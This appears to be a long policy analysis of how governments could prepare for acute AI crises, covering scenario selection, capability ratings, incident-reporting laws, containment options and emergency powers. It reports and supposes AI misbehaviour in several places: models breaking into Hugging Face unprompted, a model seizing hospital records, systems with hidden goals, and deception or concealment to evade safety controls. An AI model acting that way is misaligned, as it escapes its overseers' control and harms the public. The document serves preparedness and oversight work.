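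The UK Government's solution has been to treat AI as a chronic risk, one that does its damage gradually over years, and to include it in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate list of 26 long-term problems such as climate change and biodiversity loss. In its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, the government said that it generally handles chronic risks through changes in strategy or policy rather than emergency responses. That makes sense for AI's slow effects on jobs, but a model that suddenly started locking patient records would need an emergency response.

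In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, Dan Jarvis (2026) did not promise to add them. He said that the science and technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios, but he did not mention a response plan attached to it. The July edition of the national register still treats AI as a chronic risk. Departments must now show how chronic risks make sudden events worse, so they can consider AI when assessing an ordinary cyberattack. This helps them prepare for a gang that uses a model to hack hospitals, but it helps much less with loss of control, where nobody is directing the model.

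### Planning for many futures

Dutch flood planners face a similar difficulty. Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise this century. If planners build for a high forecast, they may waste billions, and if they build for a low one, people may drown. So they work out how much sea-level rise each defence can withstand, what could replace it, and how long the replacement would take.

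Suppose an existing barrier is safe until the sea has risen 60 centimetres and a new one takes 20 years to build (the numbers are invented). The rise at which construction has to start is:

starting point = limit of the old barrier − yearly rise × years to build

If the sea rises 1 centimetre a year, the trigger for starting work is 40 centimetres of rise, but planners have to lower it to 20 centimetres if measurements show the sea rising twice as fast. The faster rise is a signpost, a development that planners monitor to know when to revise the plan. Before work starts, they can take cheap steps that keep their options open, such as banning new houses on the land that a wider dyke would need.

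This approach belongs to a field called decision making under deep uncertainty, which covers problems where experts can't agree on probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues note that it has also shaped American defence planning and the supervision of banks.

Measurements give AI planners less warning than they give the Dutch. The sea won't rise 40 centimetres between two measurements, but a new AI model can suddenly do things its predecessor couldn't. If a measure takes years to build, even a carefully chosen trigger may therefore come too late. Officials need to build some things before any trigger is reached, so they still have to choose which ones despite unreliable forecasts.

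One way to choose is capability-based planning, in which planners ask which response capabilities would help across many scenarios instead of which scenario is most likely. A response capability is something a government can do in a crisis, such as identifying the source of an attack. Officials can often say what they would need if a model escaped, even when they have no idea how likely that is.

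### Building a balanced set of scenarios

A careless choice of scenarios can reintroduce the problem of unreliable forecasts. In the mid-2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security used the 15 National Planning Scenarios to draw up its Target Capabilities List, an inventory of what the country should be able to do in an emergency. Because 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, a capability that helped only after terrorist attacks could be useful in up to 12 of them, while one that helped only in earthquakes, hurricanes and influenza pandemics could be useful in at most three. The choice of scenarios therefore tilted the list toward terrorism without anyone having to claim that terrorism was four times as likely as everything else.

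Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing scenarios systematically. They start with four threat classes: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and seizure of power. For each class, they pick three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes, and look for a scenario that matches each combination of answers.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
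| Cyberattack | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few people have access to the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological weapons | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the user have authority to use the AI this way? | Do only a few people have access to the AI? |
| Loss of control | Do only a few people have access to the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
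| Seizure of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the user have authority to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, so four classes would give 32 scenarios. The collection has 28 or 29, as the count differs between parts of the paper. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers chose the most severe.

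The American events of 2026 show why the combinations are useful. In June, officials feared that people would use Fable 5, a widely available product, to hack. On the cyberattack axes, that would be an intentional attack, directed by a human, using a model that many people can access. In July, models broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and one of them existed only inside OpenAI. The July event was the opposite of the June fear on all three axes. A planner who had filled in every combination would have had to consider something like it.

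None of the six axes concerns how fast a crisis unfolds, although warning time largely determines whether a government can improvise. Raters consider each scenario's timescale, but the method doesn't ensure a mix of fast and slow crises.

### Rating what a government can do

Mengesha and colleagues then describe each response capability as a function applied to a target. "Contain" is a function and "deployment" is a target, so "contain × deployment" means stopping people and programs from using a model. They list 65 capabilities that a government might need.

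Raters then take one capability and one scenario at a time. They answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and give two scores from 1 to 3.

| Criterion | What the rater decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does this scenario create a need for the capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared for it? | Yes or no |
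| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How far would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Side effects (X) | What harm would using it do? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe) |

A side effect is severe if it lasts for years after the measure ends or affects people who were in little danger to begin with. Raters write down their reasons before giving a score. If a capability isn't applicable, they skip the other four criteria.

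Raters look for the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the measure could reach its target. In the hospital attack, that might be when the second hospital reports an intrusion. To judge whether the measure is deployable, they also look for the last moment before delay would make it less effective or more harmful. If a government starting from nothing couldn't be ready by then, it has to prepare beforehand.

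Planners can rank the capabilities once the ratings exist. Under the no-regret rule, they count the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, does at least some good and doesn't do severe harm:

no-regret count = number of scenarios where A is yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

The table applies the rule to three capabilities and four scenarios, with invented ratings.

| Response capability | Gang attacks hospitals | Model escapes onto rented servers | Group makes a pathogen | Officials use AI to keep power | No-regret count |
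|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring agencies together | E2, X1: counts | E2, X1: counts | E2, X1: counts | E1, X2 | 3 |
| Shut down rented servers | E3, X3 | E3, X2: counts | Not applicable | E2, X3 | 1 |
| Check orders for DNA | Not applicable | Not applicable | E3, X1: counts | Not applicable | 1 |

Shutting down servers would stop the gang, but it fails the rule because hospitals elsewhere use the same servers and their patients would suffer. In the last scenario, the officials holding on to power could use the shutdown against their opponents. Bringing agencies together does little to help in that scenario because those officials run some of them.

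A government that wants only decisive measures can apply a different rule to the same ratings and require E = 3 and X ≤ 2. The counts then become 0, 1 and 1, and the measure that came first under the no-regret rule comes last. Neither rule includes the cost of building a capability, which a finance ministry would still need to know before spending anything.

### What the 2026 pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues hold their ranking "lightly". They tested the method on only 13 of their 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, all given by members of the research team. A full exercise would rate 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs, and could require up to 9,100 judgements from a single rater. The team also tried having language models do the rating, but says that researchers would first have to check such ratings against expert judgement.

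The raters judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. They also compared how often a scenario called for a capability with how often a government could improvise it. The gap was 62 percentage points for loss of control and 57 for seizure of power, but 38 for biological weapons and 36 for cyberattacks. The order is plausible even if the exact numbers aren't reliable, because health agencies and cyber security centres already exist, while no ministry has much practice at stopping a model acting on its own.

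Coordination among national institutions and joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues therefore argue that a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk it is willing to take. They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, which costs very little.

This finding is weaker than it looks, because measures that are harmless and slightly useful everywhere score well on a no-regret count. When the researchers counted only decisive measures, bringing institutions together was decisive in just 4 percent of scenarios, and containing a model's deployment in 32 percent, the highest share of any measure.

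Any ranking is also harder to use because some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. A government that acquired only the top six might still fail to stop the model. The ratings partly obscure this problem because raters were instructed to assume that whatever should follow a measure was already in place. They therefore credited coordination with later steps that a real government might be unable to take. Planners should check whether the capabilities they choose would together form a complete response to at least one scenario.

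Existential scenarios required only four capabilities that less severe global catastrophes did not: containment of computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. Only seven scenarios counted as existential, and 52 capabilities remain unrated, so a full exercise could easily lengthen the list.

### Whether equal weights hide a forecast

A no-regret count gives every scenario equal weight. A sceptic can fairly object that this is an implicit forecast, because treating four scenarios equally ranks the options as if each scenario had a 25 percent chance. Mengesha and colleagues concede this. Without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios in the collection determines the weighting, but adding weights brings back the predictions they wanted to avoid. Their preference for severe scenarios also skews the collection.

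The effect can be large. Suppose a planner who worries about disease adds three more pathogen scenarios to the invented table, each with the same ratings as the first. Checking DNA orders and shutting down servers were tied at 1 of 4 scenarios. Now checking DNA orders counts in 4 of 7 and shutting down servers in 1 of 7, though nothing about the world has changed.

But planners can find out which of their conclusions depend on the weights. In the original table, bringing agencies together counts in every scenario where either of the other measures counts. No set of weights can put it below them, so officials can rank it first without any forecast. The order of the other two depends on whether an escaped model deserves more weight than an engineered pathogen. Officials who can fund both don't have to decide, and those who can fund only one need just a rough comparison of the two dangers.

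Forecasts are therefore still useful in capability-based planning, but for fewer decisions. In the House of Lords, Rees also asked for a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios are most probable, which is compatible with this approach. It makes sense for forecasters to spend their time on the comparisons that would change what the government builds.

Testing the weights doesn't help with a scenario nobody thought of. Mengesha and colleagues say another team would have drawn the boundaries differently. Publishing the collection would at least let outsiders point out what is missing. Mengesha and colleagues also think allies could share it easily because it contains no secret intelligence. A House of Lords committee complained in its 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, that secrecy around the UK's risk assessment kept experts from challenging it properly.

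### AI Scenarios 2030 and the National Capabilities Assessment

The UK has official AI scenarios and an official review of what the country can do in an emergency, but it has not yet connected them.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios. They differ on six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces and how far countries cooperate. Officials first developed the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. That version used five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Officials removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, and the experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five most varied and informative.

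| World | AI progress by 2030 | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited use, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Downloadable models nearly match the best private ones, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Allies share safety standards, and humans stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces many workers, and most of the profits go overseas |
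| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for these worlds and says the real future will mix elements of several. It intends policymakers to test their plans against them. For example, a British playbook might rely on ordering a developer to switch off a model. In Open Frontier, that order would often be useless because attackers could run a downloaded model themselves. In Take-Off, the United States controls access to the leading systems, so a British minister would depend on Washington. A planner who tested the playbook against both worlds would look for a measure that doesn't go through the developer, such as disconnecting the hospitals.

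These worlds describe general conditions rather than what a government would have to do on a particular day. Mengesha and colleagues compared them with their own crisis scenarios and found that every crisis could happen in at least two of the five worlds. But most of the crises could not happen in Slow Burn, and the collection as a whole fitted Take-Off better. An official who is confident that the future will resemble Slow Burn would therefore see less need for many of the capabilities, but would have to be very confident to justify ignoring the other four worlds.

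The UK government reviews its response capabilities through the National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 capabilities. It was also the first with a dedicated red team, a group whose job is to challenge the conclusions, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The results are internal. The Cabinet Office says it is "actively addressing the systemic findings" but doesn't say what they are.

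The assessment is a form of capability-based planning, but officials test capabilities against the reasonable worst cases in the government's planning assumptions. If no worst case involves a sudden loss of control, nobody has to show that the country could respond to one. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the UK's only current route to acute AI preparedness, and note that no institution is responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments.

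Adding a few AI crises to the planning assumptions would be cheaper than setting up a new process. The Cabinet Office may soon have an opportunity to do this, because it is reviewing how it assesses risks, including whether to use several scenarios for each one, and plans to make changes from 2027. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Critical capabilities* recommended an audit that also covers businesses and charities. This would help too, since companies hold much of the relevant expertise.

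### Triggers and if-then commitments for governments

Deciding which capabilities to build doesn't settle when to use them, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method sets no triggers. AI developers have tried to fill a similar gap with "if-then commitments". If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, then the company takes certain precautions, such as restricting access. These commitments don't require anyone to predict when the ability will appear.

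A government can make the same kind of commitment, but it has more to arrange. For example, a health ministry could commit to telling hospitals to cut outside connections within 24 hours if a public model can take over a hospital network without expert help. Someone has to test models for this ability, and officials have to agree on what "without expert help" means. The ministry also needs the authority to give the instruction and a way to reach every hospital at night.

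The UK has something like this for other emergencies. The Cabinet Office has written internal plans for each catastrophic risk, and the UK Government says they contain "indicative thresholds" for when the Cabinet Office should take over the response. As long as AI is classed as a chronic risk, these plans probably cover it only when it causes an emergency such as a power cut.

Officials may disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. This could happen with the warning system proposed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which adapts a method from intelligence agencies. The system tracks seven kinds of behaviour, including deception and unauthorised attempts to acquire resources, and sorts the evidence into levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour has occurred only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in real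 use, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

The Hugging Face break-in would be hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company, which suggests level 4. OpenAI would have had reason to argue for the lower level and Hugging Face for the higher one. The scale could still be useful if officials had named one body to decide and given it a deadline. They could also agree that the higher level applies for a few days if the body can't decide, provided the first measures impose little burden and are easy to reverse. Preserving computer logs would qualify, but shutting down a product that hundreds of millions of people use would not.

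Some triggers should start preparations instead of a response. Three weeks' warning of an attack is too little time to recruit vetted technical staff, so officials could agree to start recruiting when a model first shows the relevant ability in a laboratory. The longer a measure takes to prepare, the weaker the evidence they should require before starting, and for the slowest measures it may be better to start without a trigger.

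Signposts keep the underlying scenarios up to date. Mengesha and colleagues warn that without them, a collection of scenarios will go out of date like the National Planning Scenarios, which continued to shape the American list long after the threats had changed. AI scenarios go out of date much faster. The Government Office for Science wrote its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later.

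It also cites a measurement that could serve as a signpost. The length of software task that the best models could complete with about a 50% success rate rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. If officials had agreed to review their scenarios after every tenfold increase, they would have reviewed them twice in those two years. The measurement covers only software tasks, so planners would need other signposts for biology and for how much control people give to AI systems.

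## What an AI response plan contains

A trigger only starts the response. Suppose again that an AI model on rented servers is locking patient records at forty hospitals. Officials have to find out what is happening, decide who is in charge, choose which legal power to use, limit the damage, tell the public and get the hospitals running again, in roughly that order.

The published outlines for AI each cover part of this sequence, and most of them deal with loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND paper by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), organises its advice around detection, escalation and containment. Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* starts once officials have confirmed the event and goes on to containment and recovery. Gruetzemacher describes another RAND paper, by Boudreaux and colleagues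 (October 2025), as an initial outline that concentrates on the institutions a government needs first.

### Detecting the event

At the hospitals, the first sign of trouble may be that a nurse can't open a record. Someone then has to notice that several hospitals have the same problem and suspect that an AI model is the cause.

Governments depend on developers for much of their warning. According to Somani and colleagues, detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. A model may behave differently in use than in a test, and there may be nobody monitoring a downloaded copy. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on what loss of control means and what would count as evidence of it.

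Wasil and colleagues propose that officials interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, and that inspectors be placed inside companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants. This could work well for a danger that builds up in a laboratory over several weeks. It would help less with an attack on hospitals, which may well know about it before the developer does. A plan therefore also needs a phone number that hospitals and server companies can call at any hour, and a list of questions for the official who answers. Otherwise forty hospitals may each report a separate computer fault, and officials may not realize that the reports describe one attack.

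Gruetzemacher leaves detection out and argues that a response should still work when detection is poor. This argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework, which requires extremely confident verification before a government takes the most drastic measures.

### Reporting it to the government

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March brought the New York act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting.

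The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice sets out their deadlines.

| Law | In force | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Review it, pass it on, and publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
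| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Write rules and enforce the law |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | From August 2026 under the original timetable | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market regulators | Investigate, and order a product off the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Since August 2025 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office | Demand information, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict or recall it |

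Article 73 is less settled than the table suggests, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems. In the United States, Congress has not passed the AI Incident Reporting Act, and the Super Intelligence Force was still working on national reporting standards in November. State reports may not be a secure substitute, because a draft House bill would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

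Most of these deadlines are too long for an attack that unfolds in hours. California's also runs only from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes a week to notice one hasn't missed the deadline. For the most urgent cases, the statute lets the developer notify whichever police or public safety agency suits the incident, which could easily be one that doesn't know about the plan.

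California's law also covers a narrow set of events, which it calls "critical safety incidents". The National Law Review lists death or injury caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law.

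*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a much wider definition. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak would probably have qualified, even though it harmed nobody. Nuclear power and aviation regulators also collect reports of near misses.

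Ortega's definition has two weaknesses. Developers would write the claims that determine what they must report, so a regulator would have to reject vague ones. The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would probably have missed the July break-in, which began in an internal test. Ortega notes, however, that developers could write such cases for internal models too.

### What the recipient can do with a report

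A California incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model, according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack. The report doesn't have to include where the model is running or whom to call at the company, though the emergency office can ask for more information.

The office also can't order the developer to do anything. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025), but these punish a developer for breaking the law and don't stop an attack. The legislature found that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025). The law provides for monitoring and assessment, but the response depends on powers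 the state may or may not have under other laws.

The Future Society also argues that "reporting is not response". The EU AI Office is better placed to respond because it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it still needs a duty officer who reads reports at weekends. A useful plan would say who reads each report, how soon that person must call back, and which other agencies they must tell.

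### Deciding how severe it is

The severity rating determines whom officials alert and which measures they consider. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent procedure across companies' safety frameworks for escalating one.

Researchers also define loss of control differently. Gruetzemacher counts only catastrophic cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades cases by how severe and lasting the harm is, so it includes much smaller failures. Whittlestone and Hobbs, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, look at whether a system has the wrong goals, whether people can correct it, and how much power it has. Officials who take the first call need a broad definition,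 because they are unlikely to know yet whether the event will become a catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. Each class has one set of measures for a hostile AI system, which might adapt to whatever the government does, and another for accidents, such as many systems interacting faster than people can follow.

| Class | Hostile system | Accident |
|---|---|---|
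| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Automatic cut-offs within one organisation; points at which a human must approve |
| 1 | Closing parts of networks; cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; national limits on networks and computing |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure, including power | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The classes are useful for listing options, but officials can't use them to choose one. An incident belongs to Class 1 if it is severe enough to justify significant restrictions on infrastructure, but whether those restrictions are justified is what a minister needs to decide. A workable scale would use facts that a duty officer can check, such as how many hospitals have lost their records, whether that number is rising, and whether the developer can stop the model.

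Each level should also have a fixed consequence. Under PPD-41, a 2016 US presidential directive on cyber incidents, agencies form a joint coordination group when an incident is rated "significant". In *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) still saw a need for government and companies to agree on how to decide that an incident is significant. AI planners should expect the same problem, since even experienced cyber responders have it.

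### Naming the lead agency

At least four agencies have a claim to lead the response to the hospital attack: the health ministry, the cyber security agency, the police and the body that tests AI models. PPD-41 assigned the FBI to pursue the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security to help victims, and the intelligence director to support both, but it assigned nobody to deal with the AI model.

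Australia has a similar gap. Its crisis framework assigns a lead minister and a coordinating department to each type of hazard, and the closest type to an AI crisis is a cyber incident. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that this category fits poorly. The framework defines a cyber incident as one that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these, so the wrong minister might take charge, advised by the wrong experts.

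The hospital attack meets the cyber definition, and so would many AI incidents, so cyber arrangements are a reasonable place to start, as long as the plan also covers incidents that don't fit them. The plan could name an agency to lead for the first 24 hours, whatever the cause, and hand over once officials know what they are dealing with. Otherwise agencies may spend those hours arguing about the cause to settle who is in charge.

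The agency that leads the response should help write the plan. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents*, by Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, recommends a planning team with a lead entity and representatives of the main organisations that would respond. Otherwise, planners may give a job to someone who doesn't think it is theirs, as happened with Louisiana's transport department.

### Invoking legal powers

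For each measure in the plan, lawyers need to identify the statute that authorizes it, the official who can sign the order, the evidence that official needs, and the company that will receive the order. This would be difficult in the United States, because Congress wrote the powers most likely to apply for other purposes. The June suspension order relied on export law, which restricts foreigners' access to technology. The main emergency economic law requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. A provision of the Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities, but only in war or under threat of war. An American model that escaped onto American servers might meet none of these conditions.

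A plan could also use court warrants. In April 2021 a judge allowed the FBI to remove malicious software from hundreds of hacked computers in the United States without asking their owners first. A similar warrant might work against a model if investigators knew which machines it was on.

California may create a more direct power. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models promptly. In September 2026 he ordered agencies to develop recommendations on "kill switches", embedded auditors and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The state announced its next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Californian bills usually take effect the following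 January, and a bill needs a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner (Moses, 2026).

### Whether standing powers invite abuse

A law that lets ministers quickly switch off an attacker's servers could also let them switch off a critic's. Officials could describe an opposition group's computers as an AI threat and keep the evidence secret. This risk is especially serious because seizures of power are among the harms that AI planners are supposed to prevent.

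But a government without a power written for AI emergencies may stretch one written for something else, as the Commerce Department did in June. The 2018 export law exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, and officials gave no reasons in their letter. A carefully written emergency power could have given Anthropic more protection.

Time limits are the most common safeguard, but they work only if renewal is hard. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it and notifies Congress, and presidents have renewed the one concerning Iran every year since 1979. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to end an emergency. Congress voted in 2019 to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the southern border, but he vetoed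 the resolution.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is stricter. Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament hasn't approved them, and ministers can't use them to ban strikes. But ministers responded to Covid-19 without the act, imposing the lockdown under a public health law that gave Parliament about four weeks to approve urgent measures. Strict limits on one power achieve little if officials can choose a looser one, so a law that creates a new AI power should bar officials from using other powers in the situations it covers.

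Court review is the stronger protection if it is quick. For the hospital attack, a legislature could let a named official cut off specified servers for 48 hours. The owner could then turn them back on unless a judge had extended the order. The judge would need a technical adviser from outside the ministry, because otherwise the government would supply all the evidence. The law could also require officials to give the legislature their reasons at once and publish them within a month.

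None of this would stop a government that ignores its courts, but in a country where judges can still overrule ministers, a narrow power that expires automatically seems safer than improvising. The case for a general power to shut down networks is much weaker, because it would affect people unconnected to the attack and would be far more useful to someone trying to hold on to office.

### Limiting the harm

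Wasil and colleagues suggest three steps for the first 48 hours of a loss-of-control emergency inside a company: halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. They say the government has few options once a foreign power has stolen the weights, so most of the effort must go into preventing the theft.

In the hospital case, officials could restrict access to the model, ask the server company to isolate particular machines, or disconnect the hospitals. Grundy and Sadler want the plan to set out who can authorise each option and what else would stop working. A simple comparison shows why that second question is so important. Shutting down servers is worth it, on average, if:

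chance that the threat is real × loss the shutdown would prevent > cost of the shutdown

Suppose a shutdown would prevent $5 billion of losses if the threat is real, and would cost other users of the servers $2 billion (both numbers are invented). Officials should then act only if they are more than 40 percent sure the threat is real. If those users had backups that cut their losses to $500 million, the threshold would fall to 10 percent. Gruetzemacher's main argument for spending on supplies of food, medicine and power is that leaders will be more willing to contain a dangerous system if containment does less damage. The same spending would also make a mistaken or malicious shutdown easier to order, which is another reason to have the safeguards in place first.

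Gruetzemacher also proposes "circuit breakers" for accidents. These would act automatically, like the rule that halts trading on US stock exchanges for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7 percent. Gruetzemacher argues that governments could start installing them now with fairly little political difficulty, because markets, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them.

The comparison with stock markets is only partly convincing. Exchanges can measure the index every second, but no single number shows that AI systems are getting out of control. Gruetzemacher also wants systems to stay disconnected if the circuit breaker itself fails. That is sensible for a trading program, but it could harm patients if surgeons depend on the system. Planners would have to decide for each use whether a failure should disconnect the system, and would probably start with organisations that can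 manage without AI for a day.

### Informing the public

On 13 January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the islands. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones, partly because it had no message ready for a false alarm.

An AI plan needs draft messages for the likely events and for mistakes, and one official who can approve them at night. In the hospital attack, patients mainly need to know which hospitals can treat them. Officials should tell them this even before knowing whether an AI model is responsible, and should say plainly that they don't know yet. If officials first blame a criminal gang and then blame an escaped model, people may not believe their next statement.

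Some details of an incident need to stay private for a while, since describing an unrepaired weakness can help other attackers. Officials should agree in advance which ones, or a cautious press office may withhold everything. People also need a way to check that a message is real, because anyone can use AI to imitate a minister's voice. A government could announce beforehand that it will publish every instruction in one place and repeat it through a broadcaster that doesn't depend on the internet.

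### Recovering

The hospitals may still be unsafe after the records are recovered. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it, and warns that a government that lifts its measures after containment alone may face the same crisis again. Systems should therefore restart in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them.

A plan has to name the person who decides whether the checks are good enough. The developer and the server company lose money every hour of a shutdown, so they will want to restart early, while an official who fears blame may keep everything switched off. Written conditions for ending each measure would help with both problems. Anthropic had to negotiate in June because no such conditions existed.

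The plan should also settle the order in which services return and who pays for the losses. Emergency departments would presumably come before billing. If a shutdown turns out to have been unnecessary, the companies that lost business will ask the government for compensation, and officials who have no answer may hesitate to order another shutdown.

### Reviewing what happened

Ortega proposes letting a government agency examine the model and the developer's documents after an incident to find the cause, and then require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. The power to require fixes is the more unusual of the two, because often only the developer involved in the incident changes anything.

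Ortega borrows from US aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to turn them into rules. This separation lets investigators criticise the regulator. It would also be useful for AI, because government testers might have examined the model before its release and missed the problem.

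Investigators also need people to speak frankly, so courts can't use the safety board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar but weaker protection. Zhang and colleagues note that reporting a serious incident under the code doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing.

A review body also needs protection from the government in power. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order, was investigating Chinese hacks of American telephone companies in January 2025 when the new administration dismissed its members. A board created by statute, with fixed terms for its members, would have been harder to stop.

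### What countries have in place

Grundy and Sadler call China the only country with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. That is technically fair, but the plan itself has little detail on AI. Zhang and colleagues note that the February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security among areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". The detail is in the four-stage guide of September 2025, which is mostly for companies. Under the guide, companies should monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically, act quickly and assess their own response afterwards.

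The guide is therefore closer to a playbook for a developer than for a ministry. This may matter less in China than elsewhere, because the country's general emergency system already assigns responsibilities and lets officials mobilise resources quickly. That system largely matches the level of government in charge to the severity of the event, which works well for an earthquake but is harder to apply to a model running in several provinces at once.

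Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on the existing crisis framework. Grundy and Sadler want AI to be a separate category with its own plan, and want critical infrastructure law to clearly cover large AI data centres. They also point out that AI developers and data centre operators mostly don't know the officials who would call them in a crisis. The government could fix that without creating a new category. It could add an AI annex to its cyber plan and introduce them to those officials this year, which would be quicker than changing the law.

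The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 handles AI incidents through cybersecurity. It directs NIST to include AI in the standards and methods of incident-response teams, and CISA to revise its cyber playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs consult AI officials. These changes would help with something like the hospital attack, but much less with a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The Future Society says no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

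The broadest comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026.

| Arrangement | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 of 24 |
| Responding, coordinating, recovering and reviewing | About 40 percent |
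| Notifying other countries and holding joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Limiting what deployed systems can do | 5 of 24 |

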